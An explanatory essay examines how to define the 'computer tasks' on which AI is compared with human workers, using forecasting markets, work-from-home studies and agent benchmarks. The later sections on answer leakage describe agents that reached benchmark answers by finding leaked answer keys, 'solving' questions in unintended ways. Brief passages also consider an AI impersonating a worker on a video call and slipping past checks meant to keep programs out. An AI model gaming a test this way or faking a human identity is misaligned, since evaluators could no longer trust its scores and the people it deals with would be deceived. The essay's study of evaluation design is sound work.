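# What counts as a computer task when AI is tested against human workers

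## The forecast and the three example tasks that raised the question

Claims that artificial intelligence matches human workers usually cover only work done at a computer. The claim is that AI can do all, most or some percentage of the computer tasks that a person can do. Whether this is true depends on how well the AI performs and on which tasks count as computer tasks. The people making the claim often leave readers to decide what counts. A worker can arrange a meeting by email without leaving the desk, but the job isn't finished until other people answer. A video call also takes place on a screen, but the person at the other end expects to see a particular face.

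Most AI systems tested on this sort of work are agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a browser, a terminal or a mailbox, to act in several steps. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the change from a plain language model to an agent as a move from predicting an answer to selecting an intervention. The agent acts, observes the result and revises its course. Researchers score agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. OSWorld, one of the benchmarks used in *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, has 369 computer tasks in real web and desktop applications. Researchers compare the AI against a human baseline, which is people's performance on the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR found that the length of task an agent can manage may differ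 by a large factor depending on the field of work and the humans used as the reference. A third party is a person or organisation that neither set the task nor is doing it, such as the colleague who has to accept the meeting.

### Ngo's forecast

Around March 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo posted a list of predictions on Twitter, then adapted it into an essay, *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He gave each prediction a more than 50% chance of coming true by the end of 2025. One was that neural nets, which include today's large language models (LLMs), would beat "any human on any computer task" that a typical white-collar worker can do in 10 minutes.

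The time limit reflects Ngo's preference for treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a matter of degree rather than a single threshold. He calls a system a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each task. A one-second AGI answers trivia questions and recognises objects in images. A one-minute AGI looks up facts and justifies opinions, a one-hour AGI copes with most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-year AGI beats people at basically everything. The limit applies only to the humans. Ngo sets aside how long the AI takes and how many copies of it run, because he thinks the obstacle is usually getting the AI to do the task at all.

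The forecast has AI beating any human at any ten-minute task at the end of 2025. This is much stricter than Ngo's framework, in which a ten-minute AGI has to beat most experts at most tasks. The date alone seems almost cautious, since Ngo thought when he wrote that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. His framework does allow for AI that beats any human, because he expects the first 100t-AGIs to be far better than any human at tasks that take time t. For ten-minute tasks, that means a 1,000-minute AGI, and 1,000 minutes is roughly two working days. But he also expected the best humans in 2025 to still be better than AI at pursuing a plan robustly over multiple days.

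His guess about the rate of progress fits the forecast even less well. When pressed in the comments below the essay, Ngo offered a "very haphazard" rule under which t starts at one second and grows tenfold every year and a half. Over the 2.75 years to the end of 2025, this gives 10^(2.75/1.5), or about 68 seconds, which is about a ninth of the ten minutes he forecast. He added that he could be persuaded to double or halve the year and a half, and halving it gives more than an hour, so the rule is weak evidence for or against the forecast. Ngo said his predictions were based mostly on intuition.

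The essay doesn't define "computer task", so it is harder to tell what he meant by it. His only example under the words "simple computer tasks" is blurring an image in Photoshop, but his examples of cognitive tasks include online errands, therapy and business negotiations, which involve much more than the computer itself. One commenter noticed that "cognitive task" is just as open in the framework and proposed fixing this with an explicit protocol for sampling task descriptions from a language model.

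### Modrák's question

The forecaster Peter Wildeford brought Ngo's prediction to a wider public with a market on Manifold, *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*. Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions about the future, and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the probability. Someone eventually has to "resolve" the market, or declare the answer, using criteria written in advance. Those criteria can be unclear in unusual cases. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, discusses a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader will lose power, which counts him as out if something prevents him from fulfilling his duties. The column asks how that market should resolve if he gets stuck in an elevator for half an hour and misses a key meeting.

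In January 2026, Wildeford would ask people for counterexamples, meaning tasks on which AI still fell short. He would judge these himself and allow 48 hours of discussion before any resolution. Manifold users would count as typical white-collar workers unless they had some skill that he wouldn't expect more than 10% of them to share. He would probably go by publicly available models, and he would not bet. The question's title compares AI with typical workers, while Ngo's forecast, which Wildeford's description restates, compares it with any human.

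None of this settled what a computer task was. Martin Modrák, a Manifold user, wrote that the definition was "doing a lot of work here" and offered two candidates. On the first, which can go by the name of the broad definition, a computer task is anything a person can achieve without moving away from the computer. On the narrow definition, a computer task is one that does not interact with anything outside the computer. He then listed three tasks on which he thought definitions might conflict:

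- using email to schedule a meeting with A, B and C;
- finding datasets of age-based mortality in Cambodia;
- making a video call to his boss while pretending that he was still in his office.

A reply counted the meeting and the mortality data as computer tasks, but not the video call. It suggested that "maybe" a computer task is anything you can achieve without moving away from your computer, so long as it doesn't involve faking a human identity. This is the compromise definition, which adds the exception about identity to the broad one. Archived copies of the page don't show who wrote the reply, which matters because a ruling from Wildeford would have carried more weight in this market than another bettor's opinion.

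| Task | Broad definition | Narrow definition | Compromise definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule a meeting by email | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| Find mortality data for Cambodia | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| Call the boss on video, pretending to be in the office | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |

The narrow column follows from a literal reading. Emails go to other people and the datasets are stored on someone else's server, so both tasks involve interacting with something outside the computer.

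A person who makes the video call lies about where he is but not about who he is, whereas an AI making the call in his place would have to fake an identity. The compromise definition excludes the task for that reason. The reply doesn't explain why the AI's need to fake an identity should exclude the task, and one could just as well treat it as a reason for saying that the AI can't do the task.

Other people in the thread found further gaps. One asked about websites that block bots. In a follow-up to Modrák's question, someone asked whether the AI would get the same instructions as a human or a prompt developed over a couple of months for each family of tasks. David Bolin, another user, described adding an auto-save to some column filters at work, which had taken him five to ten minutes and required specific knowledge of his company's code. He was told that this would count.

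Nathan Young opened a parallel market on the same forecast, Manifold's *Neural Nets will beat any human on computer tasks*, with different criteria. His settled criterion admitted any task that a white-collar worker would recognise as achievable in ten minutes or less. In his draft criteria, he added that he meant work tasks themselves, such as email, Excel and Word, and not "meta tasks" such as convincing your boss you are at work or making coffee. Making coffee fails even the broad definition because the worker has to get up to do it. Convincing the boss is close to Modrák's video call. Young excluded it because it isn't part of the work, whereas the compromise definition excludes it because it requires a fake human. These reasons give different results for other tasks. Ringing a customer who must believe that the caller is human is a work task, so Young's draft would admit it, but the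 compromise definition would not. The reverse is true of keeping a chat status on "available" during a long lunch, which is a meta task but requires no fake human.

Young's commenters were also unsure which tasks counted. Jim Hays complained that the word "typical" made it hard to know what was allowed. He thought scheduling a meeting between three people seemed to be included, and pretty easy. Someone else proposed the task of convincing your boss that a human version of you had attended your performance review over Zoom, and said that the forecast, taken literally, starts to sound like a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

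### Why a single task can decide the matter

The three small examples matter because Ngo's forecast covers every task, and they would matter little if he had written "most". He forecasts that AI does better than every human at every task in T, the set of computer tasks that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. The forecast is false if even one person still does one of those tasks better. Adding tasks to T can therefore make the forecast false but never true, and removing tasks can only do the reverse. If AI beat everyone at everything in T except the video call, the forecast would be false on the broad definition and true on the compromise definition, even though the AI's abilities would be the same.

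Some bettors noticed this. One cited METR tests in which 2024 models completed about half of a set of tasks that take people 4 to 15 minutes, then pointed out that this was an average, while the market depended on the worst case. Another asked whether "any" meant 90% of tasks, 99%, or so many that Manifold's users couldn't come up with a single exception. The thread shows no answer. A commenter on Manifold gave the extreme example of typing your best guess at the US President's current location, a task at which no AI is likely to beat the President. The wording "any human" allows this counterexample, even though we learn nothing about AI from it.

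A single exception barely weakens a claim about "most" tasks, but the claim depends on what counts as one task and how much weight each task gets. Scheduling meetings, for example, is one entry in a list of office tasks, but it may fill a large part of an assistant's week. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) projects that if recent trends persist, leading models will complete most text-based tasks at minimally sufficient quality with 88% to 97% success by 2030. The projection draws on more than 6,000 tasks derived from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. It covers only text-based tasks that an LLM can address, so tasks such as a video call to the boss can't lower the percentage.

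Forecasters still make both kinds of claim. In the collection *2025 in AI predictions*, Emad Mostaque expects AI by 2026 to be better, faster and cheaper at any job that you can do "on the other side of a screen". This is close to the broad definition, and a single exception would make it false. Nikola Jurkovic's median forecast in the same collection is for AI to be better than humans at more than 95% of current intellectual labour by the end of 2029. That forecast allows for some exceptions, but testing it requires a way of measuring intellectual labour. Even the scope of "every task" can be unclear. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of 421 forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, but describes this only as "seemingly including robotics".

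Wildeford's market resolved NO on 17 January 2026. Bettors expected this: the price stood at 25% when Manifold showed 88 traders and at 14% when it showed 95, and a late commenter wrote that it felt "not close". Those prices combine a guess about AI with a guess about how strictly Wildeford would read his own question. The archived page gives no reason for the resolution, so we can't tell which definition he applied. If the AI of 2025 failed at a task done entirely on a computer, the market would have resolved NO under any of the three definitions, since they all include such tasks. If it failed only at the video call, the market would have resolved NO only under the broad definition.

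## Work done at a computer and work confined to a computer

Under the broad definition, work counts as a computer task if the worker can stay at the computer while doing it. Economists measured something close to this when offices shut in the spring of 2020 and they wanted to know how many people could keep working from home, which for an office worker mostly means working from a laptop.

### Jobs that people can do from home

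In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used survey answers from O*NET, a US database of what workers in each occupation do, to rule out any occupation that met at least one of 15 conditions. For example, they excluded an occupation if most respondents worked outdoors every day, or if the average respondent used email less than once a month. They treated every remaining occupation as one that people could do entirely from home, then used employment figures to count the jobs in those occupations.

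On this test, people could do 37% of US jobs at home. These jobs account for 46% of all wages, assuming that people in every occupation work the same hours. The authors call their estimate an upper bound because the conditions cover only clear obstacles and leave out many things that would make working at home difficult. But in 2018, before the pandemic, less than a quarter of full-time workers did any work at home on an average day.

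Dingel and Neiman's first estimate, in the March 2020 version of the paper, was 34%. They raised it to 37% after Megan Fasules pointed out a coding error. When they rated each occupation by hand instead of using the surveys, they got 32%. In *Teleworking and lost work during the pandemic* (2021), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics revised the classification using data on who had actually teleworked.

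In *Measuring Work from Home*, Buckman, Barrero and colleagues estimate that Americans aged 20 to 64 actually worked from home on a quarter of paid workdays as of 2025. Headline estimates differ widely between US surveys, but they found that the differences shrink greatly once the surveys define working from home the same way, cover the same population and ask about it in the same way.

None of these percentages is the share of work that consists of computer tasks. The broad definition classifies tasks, while Dingel and Neiman classify whole jobs. They rate only 5% of jobs among healthcare practitioners and technicians as possible from home, but a nurse who types up her notes is doing a computer task by the broad definition.

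The survey method also makes errors that matter for the broad definition. It classes childcare workers, couriers and ushers as able to work from home, and travel agents and telephone operators as unable to. Only its email condition has much to do with computer use, and childcare workers evidently meet it. Travel agents probably fail because the method rules out any occupation in which working directly with the public is very important, even though they can do that work by phone and email. Dingel and Neiman reversed all five classifications when they rated the occupations by hand.

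### Hard cases for the broad definition

The wording of the broad definition has the same weakness as the survey method. A worker can sign a paper form, water a plant or eat lunch without leaving the computer, and nobody making claims about AI means to include these. The definition also needs to say that the person uses the computer to do the task, which Modrák probably took for granted.

Even with that condition, it isn't obvious how to classify a task that also requires a phone. Researchers who build agents generally treat a phone as another computer. *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines these agents as ones that use computing devices, and gives computers and mobile phones as examples. On that view, copying a login code from the phone to the laptop is a computer task. An agent running on the laptop may still fail at it because nobody has connected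 the phone, but that failure reflects the agent's access far more than its ability. Ringing a customer is harder to classify, because the phone is then a way of reaching another person.

The **US President's present location**, an example from Manifold, raises a different problem. The President can type the answer without leaving the desk, so the task counts on the broad definition. It arguably counts on the narrow definition too, because typing a sentence into a file affects nothing outside the laptop. The AI can't do the task because it lacks information the President has. The same problem arises when someone is asked to type which of two logos they prefer. The test has to either give the AI the same information or compare it with people who also lack it, since redefining computer tasks won't help. An AI that can search for the President's public schedule might well guess better than a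 typical worker.

Most **knowledge of one firm's codebase** can be handed over to an AI agent. David Bolin claimed on Manifold that GPT-4 couldn't have added his auto-save alone, even with plugins and the code uploaded. A competent programmer from another company might not have managed it in ten minutes either, because Bolin's figure of five to ten minutes leaves out the months he had presumably spent learning how the code fits together. A fair test of the agent's ability would give it the code and whatever documents a new employee gets. Anything that only Bolin knows is more like the President's location, because the agent can't find it in those materials.

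Some computer tasks **consist mostly of waiting**. Arranging a meeting, for example, may take ten minutes of typing spread over two days. The worker will leave the computer in that time, but no step of the task requires it, so the task should count on any sensible reading. Ngo doesn't say whether the ten minutes in his forecast are working time or elapsed time, so it's unclear whether the forecast covers this task. When the wait is for a machine, an AI may have no way to do better than a human. If a worker starts an export, waits nine minutes and saves the file, an AI that does the same thing gets the same file. That matches the worker, but Ngo forecast that AI would beat every human.

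In most of these cases, the broad definition is clear enough to decide whether the task counts. The harder parts of the claim to settle are who the humans are, what the AI gets to see and how to measure the time.

### What the narrow definition leaves out

Read literally, the narrow definition excludes nearly all email and browsing, along with the meeting and the mortality data. It still includes work such as formatting a document, blurring an image or adding up a column in a spreadsheet, but only if the file is on the worker's own disk and not on a shared drive.

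This is a strange result for a definition of office work. Dingel and Neiman took the near-absence of email as a sign that people could not do a job from home. Another commenter on Manifold doubted that AI would manage to give colleagues feedback or negotiate the purchase of a payment system, which the commenter said people could do "somewhat" by email. Jim Hays replied that most workers aren't managers and that nobody could write the request for proposals in ten minutes. Both objections to the example are reasonable, but Hays did not reply that email falls outside computer work.

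The definition is awkward for the AI as well. A commenter in the same thread proposed the task of drafting an email offline on a ten-year-old laptop without a dedicated graphics card. A person can do this using only the laptop, but an agent that relies on a cloud model has to connect to a server. Some models can run on a personal machine. In *AgBench*, Han and Saikumar (2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter model on a workstation, and it completed 35 of 60 tasks when given them one at a time. But that workstation had a high-end graphics card with 32 GB of memory. The narrow definition is more useful if it restricts the task and leaves open where the model runs.

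### How a sealed test works

Although hardly anyone would describe office work this way, researchers often test agents in conditions that fit the narrow definition. They use a sealed environment, which has no connection to the outside world and can be reset to the same starting state. Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, credit OSWorld with establishing tests in which an agent operates a real desktop and a program then checks its work. WebArena, an earlier benchmark, did something similar for tasks on websites. OS-Omni extends the approach to 300 tasks on Windows, Ubuntu (a version of Linux), macOS, iOS, Android and the web.

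Suppose an agent has to finish a document and email it to a colleague. The test has four parts.

1. **Starting state.** The test software restores the machine from a clean copy. It then adds the unfinished document, sets up a local mail account with messages already in it and opens the programs the agent will need. The agent takes over only once this is ready.
2. **Permitted actions.** In the main experiments, the agent sees a screenshot and its three most recent steps. It can click, drag, scroll, type, wait, or declare that it has finished or given up. On the desktop systems it writes its mouse and keyboard actions as short pieces of Python code, and the test blocks the modules that would let it edit files or run system commands directly.
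3. **Final state.** The attempt ends when the agent stops or runs out of steps. Most tasks allow 300 steps of up to three minutes each.
4. **Automatic check.** A program collects the evidence, such as the saved document and the message in the mail database, and compares it with what the task required. For an email, this can include the exact recipient, subject and text.

Shen and colleagues write the score as R(τ) = g(s_T), where τ is the record of everything the agent saw and did, s_T is the final state of the environment, and g is the check for that task. Since g depends on s_T, two agents that reach the same result by different routes get the same score. The route does matter in a few cases. Some applications log events such as payments, so the check can detect an agent that pays twice. In the 12 tasks that combine a desktop with a phone, the agent fails if it types the names of the tools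 that connect the two. The phone in those tasks is an emulator in a window on the desktop, so the agent operates it with the mouse and keyboard.

Many of the tasks would normally depend on an outside service, private data or web content that keeps changing. Shen and colleagues replace these with local files or with their own applications that work in much the same way. They built 18 applications, including an online shop, a bank, a travel site and an email program, and 180 of the 300 tasks use at least one. That 60% overstates how much of the outside world they had to replace, because some of the applications are document editors and other tools built to fill gaps in the available software.

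The results test the narrow definition under the most favorable conditions, since no task depends on a real third party. People with basic software skills took an average of about 201 seconds per task, well within Ngo's ten minutes.

| Platform | People | Best AI result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linux | 74.6% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% |
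| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% |

Averaged over these platforms and the tasks that combine two devices, people succeeded 77.3% of the time and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, 68.5%. Ngo's forecast was for the end of 2025, so AI still fell short of it well after his deadline, even on tasks confined to a computer. The models might have done better if they could have written scripts instead of being restricted to screenshots, mouse and keyboard. But anyone claiming that AI matches people at work confined to a computer would still have to specify the operating system.

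### Why researchers seal their tests

The strongest reason for sealing is repeatability. A real shop changes its prices and runs out of stock, so two agents tested a week apart would face different tasks. Shen and colleagues even fix the date in their bank at 1 June 2026. This makes comparisons fair, but it also rules out any task that requires waiting until the next day.

Even though Han and Saikumar reset the environment before every attempt, the number of successes varied by up to 6 out of 60 between repeated runs. Their environments were isolated from one another but not sealed, because some tasks needed the network. Ten of the 60 involved finding information from external sources. Researchers can therefore restore a machine's starting state without cutting it off from the network, but the information outside may change. Tasks in a fixed set may also leak into the data used to train later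 models, which is one reason Shen and colleagues plan to release new sets of 300 tasks.

Grading is also easier in a sealed environment. In one failure that Shen and colleagues describe, an agent made five confirmed travel bookings but had duplicated one and left out another. A program with access to the booking records can catch this reliably, but a real airline wouldn't open its database to researchers. Plenty of live tasks do leave their results where the user can see them, such as a message in the sent folder or an accepted invitation in the calendar. Outcomes that aren't in any database are harder to grade. For example, checking the wording of an email can't establish whether the colleague understood it. Han and Saikumar left out tasks that required human interaction or subjective assessment, which made their grading cleaner but their sample less typical of office work.

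Privacy is a weaker reason for sealing the test than it seems. A real mailbox contains other people's letters, and an agent that runs in the cloud may send them to the company that hosts the model. Han and Saikumar tracked sensitive items, such as private emails and login credentials, and found that none reached a cloud model when the whole agent ran locally. Researchers can also fill a new account on a real mail service with invented messages. Either precaution protects the user's data without sealing the test, but not the real people who write to the agent without knowing they are part of an experiment.

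The need to isolate an agent for safety depends on the task. One agent in the OS-Omni tests submitted the same bank transfer twice. No money was lost because the bank was imaginary, but the same mistake with a real account could be expensive and hard to undo. It makes sense to keep untested agents away from real payments, but there is much less reason to isolate the search for Cambodian mortality data, where the agent mostly reads public pages.

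These are often good reasons for testing AI in a particular way, but the work they exclude can still be computer work. A clerk who makes a bank transfer is doing a computer task, whether or not it would be wise to let an agent try it.

### What changes when the mail server is local

A task that uses a local copy of a mail server fully meets the narrow definition. The agent opens the same sort of program a worker would, types an address and presses send, but nothing leaves the machine. For some tasks, the test loses little by using a copy. If the job is to forward an invoice to the accounts department, the worker's part ends when the message is sent, and checking the recipient and the attachment covers most of what an employer would care about.

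Scheduling a meeting with A, B and C can be done at a computer, but it depends on how three other people respond. A test's designers could put three messages in the inbox, each listing when one person is free, and ask the agent to find a slot and send an invitation. This tests whether the agent can read and compare the messages. It leaves out the possibility that A writes back to say she has changed her mind, or that B ignores the invitation until someone reminds him. If the designers add simulated colleagues who reply, the result depends on how well the simulation behaves. A high score on such a test is evidence about the worker's side of the exchange, but the original task is done only when all three people have agreed on a time.

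The narrow definition can therefore exclude a task even if a sealed test covers part of it. A sealed test can also keep a task's name after removing the hard part, so anyone reading a benchmark score for "email" needs to know whether the test involved corresponding with another person.

### Three separate questions

Much of the confusion comes from using one label, "computer task", to settle several questions at once. The broad definition is about where the worker has to sit, and the narrow definition is about what the task interacts with. Neither covers who other people must believe the worker to be, which is the subject of the compromise definition's exception.

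The answers vary independently, as a few examples show.

| Task | Can a person do it at the computer? | Does it reach outside the computer? | Must the worker be taken for someone in particular? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blur an image on the laptop | Yes | No | No |
| Edit a document on a shared drive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Find mortality data for Cambodia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Schedule a meeting by email | Yes | Yes | No, if an assistant may do it openly |
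| Sign a personal declaration in a file on the laptop | Yes | No | Yes |
| Call the boss on video, pretending to be in the office | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make coffee | No | Yes | No |

The signed declaration meets the narrow definition. An AI can put the employee's name in the right box, but the declaration has value only if the employee made it. Scheduling a meeting, by contrast, depends heavily on other people, but they may not mind whether a person or a program proposes the times.

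When researchers seal a test off from the outside, they also remove anyone who might care who is writing, so the answers to two of these questions tend to change together. The agent in the OS-Omni bank can act for an invented account holder without deceiving anybody. At a real bank with the same buttons on the screen, it would need the customer's permission and might have to get past checks designed to keep programs out.

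## Finding data on the outside internet

Modrák's second task was to find datasets on mortality by age in Cambodia. A sealed test can include this task only if someone first decides which part of the internet to copy.

### Where the data are

Cambodia doesn't register every death, so demographers have to estimate how many people die at each age. Several organisations publish estimates, some as life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age.

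| Source | What it offers | Access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN *World Population Prospects* | Life tables for every year since 1950 | Open download |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Life tables from 2000 onwards | Open download |
| National censuses of 1998, 2008 and 2019 | Population by age, with mortality estimates in the reports | Open reports; archives such as IPUMS International ask researchers to register for individual records |
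| Demographic and Health Surveys, most recently 2021–22 | Deaths of young children, and of adults up to about 50 | Open reports; individual records on application |

A worker who knows about the UN tables can download them well within Ngo's ten minutes, but judging them takes more knowledge. For countries without complete death registration, the WHO relies heavily on the UN's estimates, so an agent that cites WHO and UN figures as independent confirmation has made a mistake that a demographer would probably catch.

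The individual survey records are harder to get. An applicant gives a name, an institution and a description of the research, and staff decide whether to grant access. An agent could fill in the form for a researcher, but the terms would bind the researcher. The terms also restrict sharing the records, so she may have to ask whether she can load them into a cloud model. In early 2025 a pause in US foreign aid stopped the survey programme from handling data requests, so neither a person nor an AI could have got the records by applying then.

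### What a gradable answer looks like

Modrák's wording leaves out the year, the sex and the measure. One examiner might accept a link to the UN's website, while another might expect three sources and a note on their quality. A narrower question would have a definite answer: "Using the 2024 revision of *World Population Prospects*, give the probability of dying within each five-year age group for Cambodian men in 2019, and link to the file."

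The measure has to be explicit because mortality tables often contain two similar columns. The death rate m is the number of deaths per person per year. The probability q is the chance that someone who enters an age group dies before leaving it. For a group n years wide,

q = n·m / (1 + (n − a)·m),

where a is the average number of years that those who die in the group live within it. Take an invented rate of 0.004 for a five-year group, with a = 2.5. Then q = 0.02/1.01, or about 0.0198. An agent that copies the wrong column is off by a factor of almost five, even if it found the right file.

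The examiner could mark such a table cell by cell, as the benchmark DeepWeb-Bench does for tasks that compare eight entities on eight measures. According to *Web$hell* (2026), a language model checks each cell against a reference answer and marking criteria, which allow partial credit and specify when the agent should report that information is unavailable. The rule on unavailable information would be useful for the Cambodia table, because an agent using only the household surveys should leave the cells for people in their seventies empty, as the surveys don't cover them.

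The link also matters because a model may be able to recite some of the UN's figures from its training data. That might satisfy the user, but it isn't evidence that the model can find data.

### Reading an outside system and changing it

Downloading a table and booking a flight both fail the narrow definition, but they differ greatly in practice because only the booking asks a server to change something. The HTTP standard, which sets the rules for requests between browsers and web servers, calls a request "safe" if the client neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. A request is still safe if the server logs the visit, because the client didn't ask it to.

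Under this test, **submitting a search form** counts as reading because the agent asks only for results, even though it sends text that the server may store.

**Creating an account** counts as a change because it leaves a record that outlasts the task, usually under a real person's name. Filling in the form takes little skill, so the main question is whether the agent has that person's permission. A form that requires the visitor to claim to be human raises a separate problem about identity.

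**Accepting terms of use** is the hardest of the three cases, because it may change only one ticked box on the server but can commit the user or their employer to obligations. AI researchers also encounter such terms when they collect web pages for tests. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers search over two large collections, one available immediately and the other only to people who sign a data licence. It seems best to treat acceptance as a change, and to ask whether the task leaves anyone with a new record or obligation rather than how much data it changes.

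The Cambodia task therefore requires only reading if the agent uses the UN's file, but it involves a change if the agent applies for survey records. Test designers have mostly kept to reading when they use the live web. GAIA, a 2023 benchmark of questions for AI assistants, relies on web browsing, but *AIOS* (2024) notes that it deliberately leaves out uploading files and posting comments.

### When the pages change

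Even tasks that only require reading are hard to test on live sites. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks from Mind2Web, an early collection of web tasks, expired within a year. Tasks that require collecting many items are especially fragile because product listings and review counts change so often, so *WebChoreArena* (2025) avoids live sites. The UN also recalculates past years with each revision of its tables, so the right figure for 2019 depends on which revision is used.

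One remedy is to ask questions whose answers stay the same. GAIA has 466 questions with short, unambiguous answers. At its launch, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored about 15%, according to *WebForge*. Even with fixed answers, the GPT-4 score wasn't repeatable, because the plugins often changed or disappeared. *GAIA* (2023) therefore calls it an "oracle" estimate, based on plugins that the researchers picked by hand for each question. In October 2025, the best result in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8%, on GAIA's 165 public questions. Newer models have probably passed that year-old figure.

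BrowseComp, from 2025, also has short answers, but they are much harder to find. *WebForge* gives early scores of 0.6% for GPT-4o and 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* reports 86.57% for a multi-agent setup. Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest as measures of the best models. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes short-answer and single-site web tasks as saturated or nearly saturated by frontier models. BrowseComp also tests something different from the Cambodia task. Its answers need no further work once the agent has found them, as *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) points out. The UN's table is easy to find but also easy to misread.

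A second remedy is to have every agent search the same dated snapshot, a copy of many web pages that researchers save on a certain day. This would work well for the UN table, because agents can read it without interacting with the UN's server. A snapshot wouldn't suit a user who wants the newest revision, and it can't process an application for survey records.

Researchers can also build a replica, a working copy of a website with fixed contents, much like the imaginary bank in OS-Omni. *REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) includes replicas of 11 well-known sites, among them Amazon, Gmail and Airbnb. But a replica of the UN's website would reveal the first step of the Cambodia task, which is working out where to look.

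Testers can also keep the live site and update the answer. Jang and colleagues describe Navi-Bench, a benchmark that bases its questions and success criteria on the current date and state of the site. The person marking the Cambodia task could do this by downloading the UN's file on the day of the test.

### When the answers leak

Test questions that stay the same for years can leak onto the internet. Researchers print examples in papers, companies publish logs, and students post exam questions on forums. An agent that searches the web may then find the answers to the test.

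Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured this on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark made from medical exams, the agent could retrieve answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It scored about 97.5% on questions where it had found only the benchmark's pages and the answer, compared with 90.2% where its searches had found no sign of the benchmark. The two groups of questions may differ in difficulty, so leaks may not explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues estimated that leaks inflated scores overall by up to 4%, which is enough to reorder close competitors but far too little to explain the rise in BrowseComp scores from 0.6% to over 86%.

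The usual first defence is a blocklist of addresses that the agent can't open during the test. When Anthropic improved its detection methods, it found 11 BrowseComp questions that its multi-agent setup had solved in unintended ways. It extended the blocklist and reran them, and the setup still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Answers can move to addresses that aren't on the list. Wang and colleagues note that checking for known data repositories misses forums and question banks. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) tested a blocklist for the related problem of keeping test questions out of training data, and found that it would have prevented only 1.5% of detected cases.

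A private test set, whose questions the designers never publish, prevents more of this but not all of it. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five routes by which answers reach a model and argue that secrecy blocks only one, the direct leak of the questions into training data. The documents behind a private question may still be public. A model may also come across the answers during the test. Because this varies from run to run, Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to report it with each score. Restricting the search to a fixed collection of pages helps prevent it. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) uses BrowseComp-style questions and restricts the search to tens of millions of Wikipedia documents.

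The answer to a data-finding task is supposed to be on the web, so a leak has to be defined carefully. Angulo and colleagues count earlier access as contamination only when it lets the system reach the score without using the ability being claimed. An agent that takes its numbers from the UN's life table has completed the task, but copying the same numbers from the examiner's answer sheet would show nothing about its ability to find data.

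### Marking without a fixed answer

Modrák originally asked for datasets, a request with no single right answer. For requests like this, researchers write a rubric, which lists the requirements a good answer must meet, and usually have a language model grade answers against it. A rubric for Cambodia might require a file that covers all ages, a working link, the year of the estimates, and a warning that the figures are estimates.

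Automated judges agreed more closely with human markers when they checked each requirement separately. Jang and colleagues measured this on 120 attempts using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.508 for a judge that gave one overall verdict on each attempt, and 0.849 for one that checked each requirement and passed the attempt only if it met them all.

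A program doesn't always check tasks more accurately than a language model does. *WAREX* (2025) used REAL's language-model evaluator for all 112 of the benchmark's tasks because it was more accurate than the hard-coded check of what the website had stored.

### Live sites and replicas in one benchmark

Odysseys, a benchmark by Jang and colleagues, has 200 tasks on the live web, many based on people's real browsing histories. One asks the agent to plan a trip to Japan for a Canadian living in the US, including visa rules, passport renewal and insurance. Some ask it to put items in a shopping basket, so even this test isn't purely reading. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model at the benchmark's launch in April 2026, met every requirement on 44.5% of the tasks.

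The best model in April 2025 completed 41.07% of the tasks on REAL's replicas. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* page lists a later result of about 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on a set of 233 items, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The replicas are tidier than real websites. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) rates them as realistic but notes that their layouts and starting data don't vary systematically.

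Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, combined tasks from both benchmarks in October 2026.

| | From Odysseys | From REAL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks kept | 38 of 200 | 36 of 112 |
| Setting | Live websites | Replicas |
| Type of task | Finding information | Taking actions |
| Requirements | 206 | 107 |
| Marking | Language model judges each requirement | Program checks the final state, all or nothing |
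| GPT-6 Astra, original wording | About 0.76 | 0.583 |

Li and colleagues report a score of 0.675 for GPT-6 Astra over all 74 tasks and 0.583 on the replicas, which implies 0.76 on the live sites. The live tasks earn partial credit and the replica tasks don't, so the higher score doesn't show that live websites are easier. Li and colleagues also left out every live task labeled hard in Odysseys, although more than half of the tasks in Odysseys are hard. Measuring what the live web adds would require setting the same task on a site and on its replica, and marking both in the same way.

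The rules for marking the live tasks suit the Cambodia example because a figure counts only if the agent visited a page that shows it, so a model can't score by giving numbers from memory. In a sample from both halves, two human markers agreed with the automated judge on about 86% and 88% of requirements.

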